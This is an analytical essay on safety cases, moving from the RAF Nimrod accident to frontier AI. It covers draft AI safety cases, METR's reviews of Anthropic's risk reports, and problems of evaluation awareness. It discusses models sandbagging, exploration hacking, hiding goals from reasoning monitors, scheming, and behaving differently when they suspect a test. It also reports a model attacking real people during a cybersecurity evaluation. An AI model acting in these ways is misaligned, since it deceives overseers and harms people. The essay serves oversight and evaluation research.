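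*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists another common criticism, that safety cases do not capture uncertainty well. Some researchers have tried to fix this by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from any of these methods. The methods' inventors usually support them with one worked example that gives a plausible answer, which is itself a way of looking only for confirmation.

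Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but reform them. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites his report as naming their use as a major contributor to the accident. He did write that they had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security, but in 2017 he still called them invaluable when properly used.

### Arguing against the case

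If authors tend to defend their conclusions, one remedy is to have someone else challenge them. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, argued in 2008 that a regime needs people who can write safety cases and people who can challenge them, and that it often lacks the second group. The Military Aviation Authority's manual repeats this advice. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was supposed to provide the challenge. A challenger needs the skill to criticise the reports, the time to read them and permission to hold up the work.

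Another remedy is to make safety case writers search for defeaters and record what they find. They could have checked the fire suppression system by walking to the aircraft, and the couplings by spending an hour with the maintenance records. Kelly and John McDermid also advised that safety cases for old equipment should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and should say where controls are inadequate. Open hazards then become part of the main message instead of an embarrassment to leave out of a presentation.

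The safety case also has to be updated when the facts change. A duct rupture on one Nimrod should have prompted a reassessment of H73 for the whole fleet, and so should each year of fuel leaks. That can only happen if the people who see the leaks know the safety case exists and can get it corrected.

Nobody has shown by experiment how much these remedies reduce bias. But each would have addressed a specific error in the Nimrod case, and they would have cost little compared with the safety case.

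### The risk case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD replace safety cases with "risk cases", a name meant to remind everyone that the job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one, backed by a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. They were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

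A risk case for the Nimrod might have started with the hot duct, the nearby fuel and the lack of fire protection, and then explained what the RAF was doing about them. That would have been better than starting with a claim that the aircraft was safe. But renaming the safety case a risk case would not have removed the bias. Haddon-Cave proposed defining it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", so authors would still have been trying to confirm a favourable conclusion.

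The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations in December 2009. Atherton (2014) lists the new name among the four it rejected, but gives no reason. The MOD may have wanted to keep a familiar term that other British industries also used. Its terminology was inconsistent at first. The government's response to another recommendation promised rules for "platform risk cases", but the MOD issued them under the title "Air system safety cases", according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* (2012). Feakins, Habli and Morgan stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not to be used alongside them.

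The MOD also rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal that the regulator own the safety cases. This probably improved on his plan, because a regulator cannot independently review a safety case it owns.

### The Military Aviation Authority

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work on 1 April 2010 as a single regulator for military flying and had about 250 staff by 2014. It rewrote the safety rules and began regular audits. Named officers at three levels, from the head of each service down to the individual unit, became personally responsible for risks to life. These officers are called duty holders.

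The MAA is independent of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, but it remains part of the MOD. The government rejected Haddon-Cave's recommendation that the MAA take over the formal release of aircraft into service, so the armed services kept that role. The MAA would check the first safety case for each aircraft and audit it afterwards. This review is stronger than the one the Nimrod received, but weaker than acceptance by an outside body.

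AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014) reports that the new regime contributed to delays for a tanker, a drone and a surveillance aircraft, and that some industry managers complained off the record. The MAA's leaders were unapologetic. The delays show that contractors could no longer count on quick approval, but not that the aircraft became safer as a result.

The 2012 audit found that the MAA had never had as many staff as planned. Five years later, the MAA External Audit Panel (2017) called it a respected and largely effective regulator but thought it still did not have enough of the right people. Military staff moved on after 15 months to two years. The MAA received about 13,000 safety reports a year, more than its staff could analyse properly. Its database showed no problems with two types of aircraft, although its staff had known of difficulties with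 both for about six months. Some interviewees worried that the people the MAA regulated were relying on it to catch their mistakes, and the panel suggested that it consider unannounced audits.

Paper safety also persisted. The MAA admits in its manual that safety cases were too often just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The MAA commissioned a study of the problem, which in October 2016 recommended clearer rules for building the argument, and MAA endorsement at key stages of a project and before an aircraft joins the military register. The MAA accepted the recommendations.

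## Draft safety cases for advanced AI and what critics found in them

Researchers began in 2024 to set out what a safety case for a frontier AI model might contain. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described the arguments a developer could use to show that an AI system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It responded to proposals that asked for proof of safety without explaining what would count as proof, such as a California bill that required a "positive safety determination".

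Later that year Buhl and colleagues connected safety cases to the safety frameworks that 16 companies had promised to publish. A safety framework is a company's general policy for managing the risks of its models, and it usually sets capability levels that trigger extra precautions. In a safety case, a company has to explain why a model below those levels is safe enough to release, not just show that it followed its framework.

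In 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) started a research programme on safety cases. Since nobody could yet write a full case for much more advanced models, AISI planned "sketches", which set out an argument in detail and include guesses about evidence that does not exist yet. Its partners included two AI developers and several research groups. Researchers disagreed about basic questions, such as whether a capable model would try to subvert safety measures. AISI took this as a reason to publish sketches early, because people can find flaws in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one.

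### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on four kinds of argument, roughly in sequence, as models become more capable. The first is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing a catastrophe. A red team works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and designs tasks that anyone following those plans would have to complete. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after extra training to help it succeed.

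Once a model does have the capability, a developer can argue that containment and monitoring would prevent the harm.

The third kind, which Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness, is the alignment argument. It holds that a model able to cause the harm will not do so, because of the goals it learned in training. The developer tests the model's behaviour in many situations and argues that it will behave the same way in use. Rare failures make this hard to show. Suppose one conversation in 10 million causes a model to do something disastrous. A developer that tests a million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten failures a day.

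A model might also behave well in tests while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. A developer could try to show that its model is not doing this, or examine the model's internal workings to find out whether it "believes" its actions are harmless. Clymer and colleagues thought both approaches would probably need fundamental advances in research.

The last kind of argument is deference, in which AI advisers judge that another AI system is safe. The developer has to show that the advisers are at least as reliable as human decision-makers and that they consistently give their best judgement. Showing that they give their best judgement requires an alignment argument, so deference moves the problem of showing alignment to a different model. That could still help if the advisers are easier to check than the system they assess. But a regulator would need its own reasons to trust the advisers,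 especially if the developer had trained them.

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 safety arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

### The cyberattack draft

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because nobody could reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm.

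The draft safety case divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the draft relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the easiest dangerous attacks because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

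The developer cannot test the claim by having amateurs attack a real power station, so it uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who use the model solve 25%, the model has helped them but has not brought them up to the apprentices' level, so the claim holds. It would fail if they solved 45%.

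The developer then has to show that the test brought out everything the model can do. Evaluators may have written poor prompts or given the model the wrong tools. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers usually address both problems by improving the prompts and tools, and training the model on worked examples, until further effort barely improves its performance.

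A reviewer could check the test result today by rerunning the exercises, reading the transcripts and trying to get a higher score from the model. But the step from the exercises to real attacks rests on unproved assumptions. Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals, and a combination of skills may be more dangerous than the separate scores suggest. A developer in a hurry to release could also choose exercises that its model happens to fail. No evidence supports several claims of completeness, such as the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that these are assumptions, and suggest that completeness may be the main difficulty for any frontier AI safety case.

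Gains in capability have since weakened this kind of argument. Frontier models are much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than they were in 2024, so a developer can't expect its best model to fail exercises set at apprentice level. A high score doesn't prove that the model could help with a real attack, but the developer has the burden of proof and can no longer cite failed exercises as evidence that the model couldn't.

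A safety case for a stronger model also can't rely on testing only the easiest attacks. It would have to show that the model gives no dangerous help to more skilled attackers, some of whom have private collections of software flaws and may get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues also thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag, but a reviewer should not assume the same of current models. The draft is still a reasonable starting point for a weaker model.

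### The debate draft

Developers often train models by having people judge their answers. This works less well when a model is more capable than its judges, because they can no longer tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, each trying to expose flaws in the other's arguments, and a human judge decides which one won. Training rewards the winner, and proponents hope this will make honesty the best way to win.

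*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the first detailed draft of an alignment argument that relies on debate. Its example is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The safety case makes four main claims.

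| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can | Scores have levelled off, and theory suggests that training can find a good solution | The models may have avoided strategies that would have scored well |
| Debaters that play this well are nearly always correct | A mathematical proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Judges may share a bias, and small errors may change the answer |
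| The error rate stays low in use | Debates about every answer and action, with regular retraining | This protects only against harms that take many errors |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, resets and a calculation of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle errors may add up over many runs |

The gap in the first claim is called exploration hacking. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it, and training cannot reinforce a move that the model never makes. The case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models have not passed up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for obtaining this evidence but say that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. They also say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main danger at this step, and they leave the evidence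 box for that claim blank.

For the second claim, they compared the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and asks a judge about each. A real debate has time to follow only one path, but that gives some idea of the full result, much as a single game of Go gives some idea of who the better player is. The comparison fails if a debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. In their version of debate, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability, which they hoped would make such arguments a losing strategy. This works only if small changes in those probabilities don't alter the final answer, and the evidence box for that is also blank.

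The third and fourth claims depend on what the paper calls a low-stakes setting, where no small group of decisions can do much damage. If the worst decision causes a loss of *ρ*, the company retrains the model every *k* decisions, and a share *ε′* of decisions stays wrong after training, then the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system, grows at most in proportion to *ρk*√*T* + *ρε′T*. The first term, averaged over all decisions, shrinks as the model keeps learning, but the second does not, so the case needs both a low error rate and a small loss from each error.

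Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent will average one bad action per run, and if bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in 10 million. But the bad actions of an agent that wants to sabotage research would not be independent. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average. Constant debate and retraining are meant to prevent this, but they have to keep the rate of bad actions low within every run, including those in which the agent has the most to gain.

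A reviewer could already check from the training records whether training has levelled off. The claim that it levelled off at honest play, rather than at a point the models preferred, depends on the missing exploration guarantee. Experimental support for debate was also limited in 2025. Debate had helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when both had much the same information. The safety case needs debate to work when the debaters are more capable than the judge, which is a different kind of advantage from having more information.

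Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They add that the third and fourth claims fail where a few errors could cause great harm, so even a completed version would support restricted use inside a company much better than public release. Researchers can still use the sketch to identify which results they would need, which was its main purpose.

### The critique from safety engineering

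Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. If so, they say, the use of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

Their main complaint is that most of the AI drafts concentrate on the decision to deploy. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. They argue that an AI developer should likewise explain how it addressed a hazard when choosing training data and methods. This criticism fits the cyber draft, which covers little besides testing the finished model and monitoring it after release. It fits the debate draft less well, since half of that argument is about training.

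They also found that the cyber draft supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence of monitoring and response plans, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. That argument would have to be that the developer will notice a new kind of attack, and stop it, before it does unacceptable harm. Stating it would let a reviewer ask how long detection takes and how fast the attack spreads. Goemans and colleagues listed slow detection and the commercial pressure against shutting a model down as defeaters, but they did not answer either.

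The third complaint is that the drafts contain too little hazard analysis. Safety engineers first identify what could cause harm, then remove those hazards where they can and reduce the rest. The AI drafts mostly start from a few dangerous capabilities or from catastrophic misalignment. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard whenever it is present or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. A regulator would have to settle this before it could tell a developer that its list of hazards was incomplete. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly find that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't match established risk management and may undermine it.

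Feakins and colleagues offer their own worked safety case. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact where it operates. They divide this goal between two hazardous events: the model giving out material useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the developer has to show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

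For weapons, the evidence includes filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's outputs. For deceptive alignment, the developer would show that training had made the model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reaches its answers. The developer would also examine the model's internals for signs that it had detected it was being tested, and use another model to monitor for deception.

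This structure makes it easy to see whether a developer has neglected a whole stage of the model's life. But the results are placeholders, such as an "X%" reduction in the risk of deceptive alignment. Even a real percentage would not show how much risk remains, and the case does not explain how large a reduction would be enough. For one piece of evidence, the case relies on training by debate and cites the debate draft, whose own writers do not yet consider it strong.

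Feakins and colleagues mention one real result of this type. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem called evaluation awareness, so the rate in normal use could be higher.

They also note that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost of reducing its probability is grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never stop adding precautions.

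### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI companies should focus on safety cases. Greenblatt (2025) argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case leads researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe, as critics said of the Nimrod case. He expects the effect to be worse at an AI company, which would probably carry on even without a good case and would want the most flattering document possible. He prefers risk reports, which gather the evidence for and against danger and need not conclude that the model is safe.

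Greenblatt also gives a counterargument to his own view. Evidence about AI risk is scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. The public will probably see this lack of evidence as a reason to stop if it expects companies to show that their models are safe, but as permission to continue if it expects evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that a bad one would be enough to provoke strong action.

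This prediction is plausible for companies that write safety cases voluntarily. Under an acceptance rule, a reviewer who recognised a bad case and was willing to refuse it would stop the launch. The rule would not remove the bias and could make it worse, because the launch would depend on the document and employees would have even less reason to look for bad news.

Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising bad ones. That fairly describes what engineers intend, but the Nimrod team was supposed to do the same. Clymer and colleagues give a more practical answer, which is to have outside experts write a "risk case" against the system. The regulator would read both sides, putting the AI system "on trial", and would pay for the opposing side if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry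 of Defence rejected risk cases. But whatever it is called, an opposing case would make someone responsible for challenging the safety case, which QinetiQ failed to do for the Nimrod. Greenblatt would also let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

### How confident a reviewer can be

Both drafts treat each claim as either true or false, but say that probabilities would be better. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) also favours claims that carry a level of confidence.

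Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the four claims in the debate draft. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Suppose also that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 10 million if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it is not. At 66% confidence, the overall yearly chance is about one in 2,900, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Even at 99% confidence, it would be about one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit in the 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

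The one-in-1,000 figure is only a guess, and safety engineers' earlier attempts to calculate confidence have not earned much trust. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a very low risk figure means little when the reviewer has ordinary doubts about the reasoning behind it. Identifying the claim that contributes most to the doubt may be more useful than the final number, because the developer then knows what to work on next.

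Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have tried to make AI safety cases easier to write and compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* classifies the claims, arguments and evidence in these cases and provides templates for combining them. It also includes patterns for common difficulties, such as a model that changes after approval. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control those changes or even hear about them.

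Another pattern is for systems that have no agreed right answer to test against. The developer argues that the new system is no riskier than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that the older system may never have had formal approval, so matching it is weak evidence of safety. The comparison is weaker still for a frontier model that can do things no earlier system could.

Their case study is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, where the possible harms are much smaller and more familiar than those in the debate draft. Templates would put the same kind of claim in the same place in every safety case, which would save reviewers time and make missing claims easier to spot. They would also make it easier to produce a document that only looks complete, which can lead to "paper safety".

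Writing a safety case for a real model imposes more discipline. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said the team had prepared detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but its focus changed dramatically once it had to work with the security and evidence it actually had.

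## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

In that talk, Sam Bowman, who led the team, was discussing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and has since published such reports regularly. They are the closest working example of an AI safety case with an outside reviewer, although METR can comment on them but not reject them.

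### The pilot report

The pilot dealt with sabotage, meaning actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) put this risk for Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". Much of the danger it considered was indirect. A model working inside an AI company might do deliberately poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, or tamper with training data so that a later and stronger model came out misaligned. Anthropic examined nine such pathways and made three general claims that counted against all of them:

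- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability arguments and the third is an alignment argument. Anthropic needed both kinds of argument as well as monitoring. Bowman reported that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody watched them.

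The evidence included capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour, and experience with Opus 4 since its release. Anthropic also cited trials in which it trained a flaw into a model to see whether auditors would find it.

No decision depended on the pilot, because customers were already using Opus 4 and Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the capability level at which its policy would have required an argument like this.

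### What METR saw and where it disagreed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from the alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

One item on the checklist concerned the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of the text while still having them. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The exchange resembles an HSE assessment issue that worked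 as intended.

METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to test whether they would give the same ones, but had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models. METR also acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

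METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, and thought the same of Opus 4.1, a slightly later version. An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. None was "critical", METR's term for a problem severe enough for it to reject the main conclusion.

The three significant issues all bear on how much a reviewer can infer from good behaviour:

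- **Hidden goals.** Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not plan a deception without writing the plan down. METR replied that training could make silence about bad goals a habit, which needs no plan.
- **Awareness of tests.** Recognising a test may also be simple enough to do without written reasoning. Opus 4 might then have behaved well in the alignment tests because it knew what they were.
- **Simple sabotage.** Anthropic had not explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would take complex actions. If a few simple steps would do, the model's unreliability at complex tasks offers little protection.

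METR also found the trials with planted flaws unconvincing. The auditors had caught behaviour that was broad, common and easy to trigger, which doesn't show that they would catch something rare or subtle.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because experience with earlier models was reassuring and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The second reason would no longer hold as models improved. The same three objections would still apply, but limited capability would no longer limit the damage.

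### The February 2026 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

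Anthropic replaced the old commitment with published safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outsider to review a Risk Report if it both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves so much out of the public version that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's financial interests, can also ask for a review.

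Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They see nearly everything in the report and have 30 days to comment publicly on the information, reasoning, conclusions and redactions. They must not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

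If a reviewer disagrees with the report, the disagreement becomes public, but the policy does not require Anthropic to do anything further, such as delay a model, change the report or reply. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who administers the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They may decide before they have the review, because the report goes to the board and the Trust after both of them have approved it, and Anthropic then has up to a week to send it to the reviewer. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

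In the same policy, Anthropic recommends a system much closer to regulator acceptance for the whole industry. It thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. But it does not commit to that standard while its competitors are not bound by it.

### Who decides that a model is "highly capable"

A model counts as highly capable when it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if models could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in pace, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year makes training nine times more effective, counting both extra computing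 power and better algorithms, a doubled year would make it 81 times more effective.

Anthropic revised this test on 8 July 2026 to clarify that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. A sensible argument for this is that the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

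The dispute continued with the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and rejects the company's decision that the model was below the threshold. The estimate shows that the question is close but doesn't settle it, because research effort and overall progress are different quantities. Anthropic can also change its own threshold, whereas a nuclear operator can argue with ONR about whether its plant meets a Basic Safety Level but can't rewrite the level.

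### From "very low" to "low"

METR continued to review Anthropic's reports through 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again called the risk very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then the 3 March revision. For the second review, METR read five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also reviewed the automated research section of the first regular Risk Report, and updated that review after Anthropic planned changes to the text.

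The terms varied a good deal from one review to another.

| METR's review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written and spoken answers | Checked it for confidential information; changed nothing |
| Misalignment section of the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
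| Automated research section of the August 2026 report | Private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. This is unfortunate, because Anthropic had just become less confident about misalignment. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

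The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and raised its rating for that risk too. A reviewer who reads only the document would be unlikely to find such an error, as with the Nimrod's missing fire suppression system.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds its misalignment argument from eight claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Together these are supposed to make hidden misalignment very unlikely, although each alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat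 unlikely".

Combining supports works only if they would fail for different reasons, as with the railway's door sensors and drivers. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models also came partly from tests. If models in general have learned to recognise tests, two supports that would each miss a misaligned model one time in ten would fail together, and the chance of missing it would stay near one in ten. Anthropic says in the report's list of limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

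In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and kept the misalignment rating at "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but said that once the company has gathered a lot of data, such ratings come down to "vibes". METR had published its two reviews of the August report about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. Anthropic had announced one new model, Mythos 5.1, before either review appeared, and released Mythos 5.2 four days after the second.

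### A model that suspects a test

In an alignment evaluation, a developer puts a model in an invented situation, hoping to learn how it would behave if the situation were real. For example, the developer might give the model a routine programming job along with a chance to cheat or to disable the software that monitors it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests of this kind on frontier models before release. It found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this problem as part of a wider weakening of several properties that let people oversee AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the Institute had expected.

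Suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests and the model behaves well in all of them. At a rate of 96%, the model considered in 960 runs that it might be in a test, so those runs show only how it behaves when it has that suspicion. The other 40 are far too few to reveal a rare failure that occurs when it doesn't. Even in those 40, the model may have recognised the test, if METR was right that a model can do so without visible reasoning.

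The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic trains its models to do the latter. To use the test results in a safety case, a developer would still have to show that the model's suspicion does not change its behavior, or that the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use.

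Anthropic's own measurements suggest that awareness of being tested has some effect on its models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, which went through transcripts of Anthropic's automated behaviour audit. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a real choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, against 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. A reviewer would need to know that before giving the audit any weight. One way to find out would be to suppress the internal signs of test awareness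 and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A model can behave worse when it suspects a test, as happened in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

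Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought the situation was simulated. This seems right, since a model that wrongly decides the people around it are fake is dangerous whatever its motives. A reviewer can therefore use a bad result to refuse a safety case, but a good result is weak support for accepting one if the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 may well be correct, but the behaviour tests alone can't establish it, so the case for it depends more on monitoring and on limits to what the model can access.

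### Rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Two other leading developers wrote something like a safety case into their rules. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the external release of a model that reaches a critical capability level, and a corporate governance body inside Google decides whether the case is good enough. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a "Safeguards Report" on models with high capability in a dangerous area. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

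Both frameworks tie the document to a release more directly than Anthropic's periodic reports do, but neither lets an outsider decide whether the release goes ahead. Anthropic stands out for how much it publishes and for inviting METR to criticise it publicly.

### Is voluntary review good enough?

Voluntary review has been fast and has not required a statute or a new agency. METR finished the pilot in ten weeks, while a generic assessment of a reactor design took about five years. Voluntary review has also produced better documents, as the correction about training pressure shows. Reviewers learned what to ask for at a time when no regulator could have written the questions.

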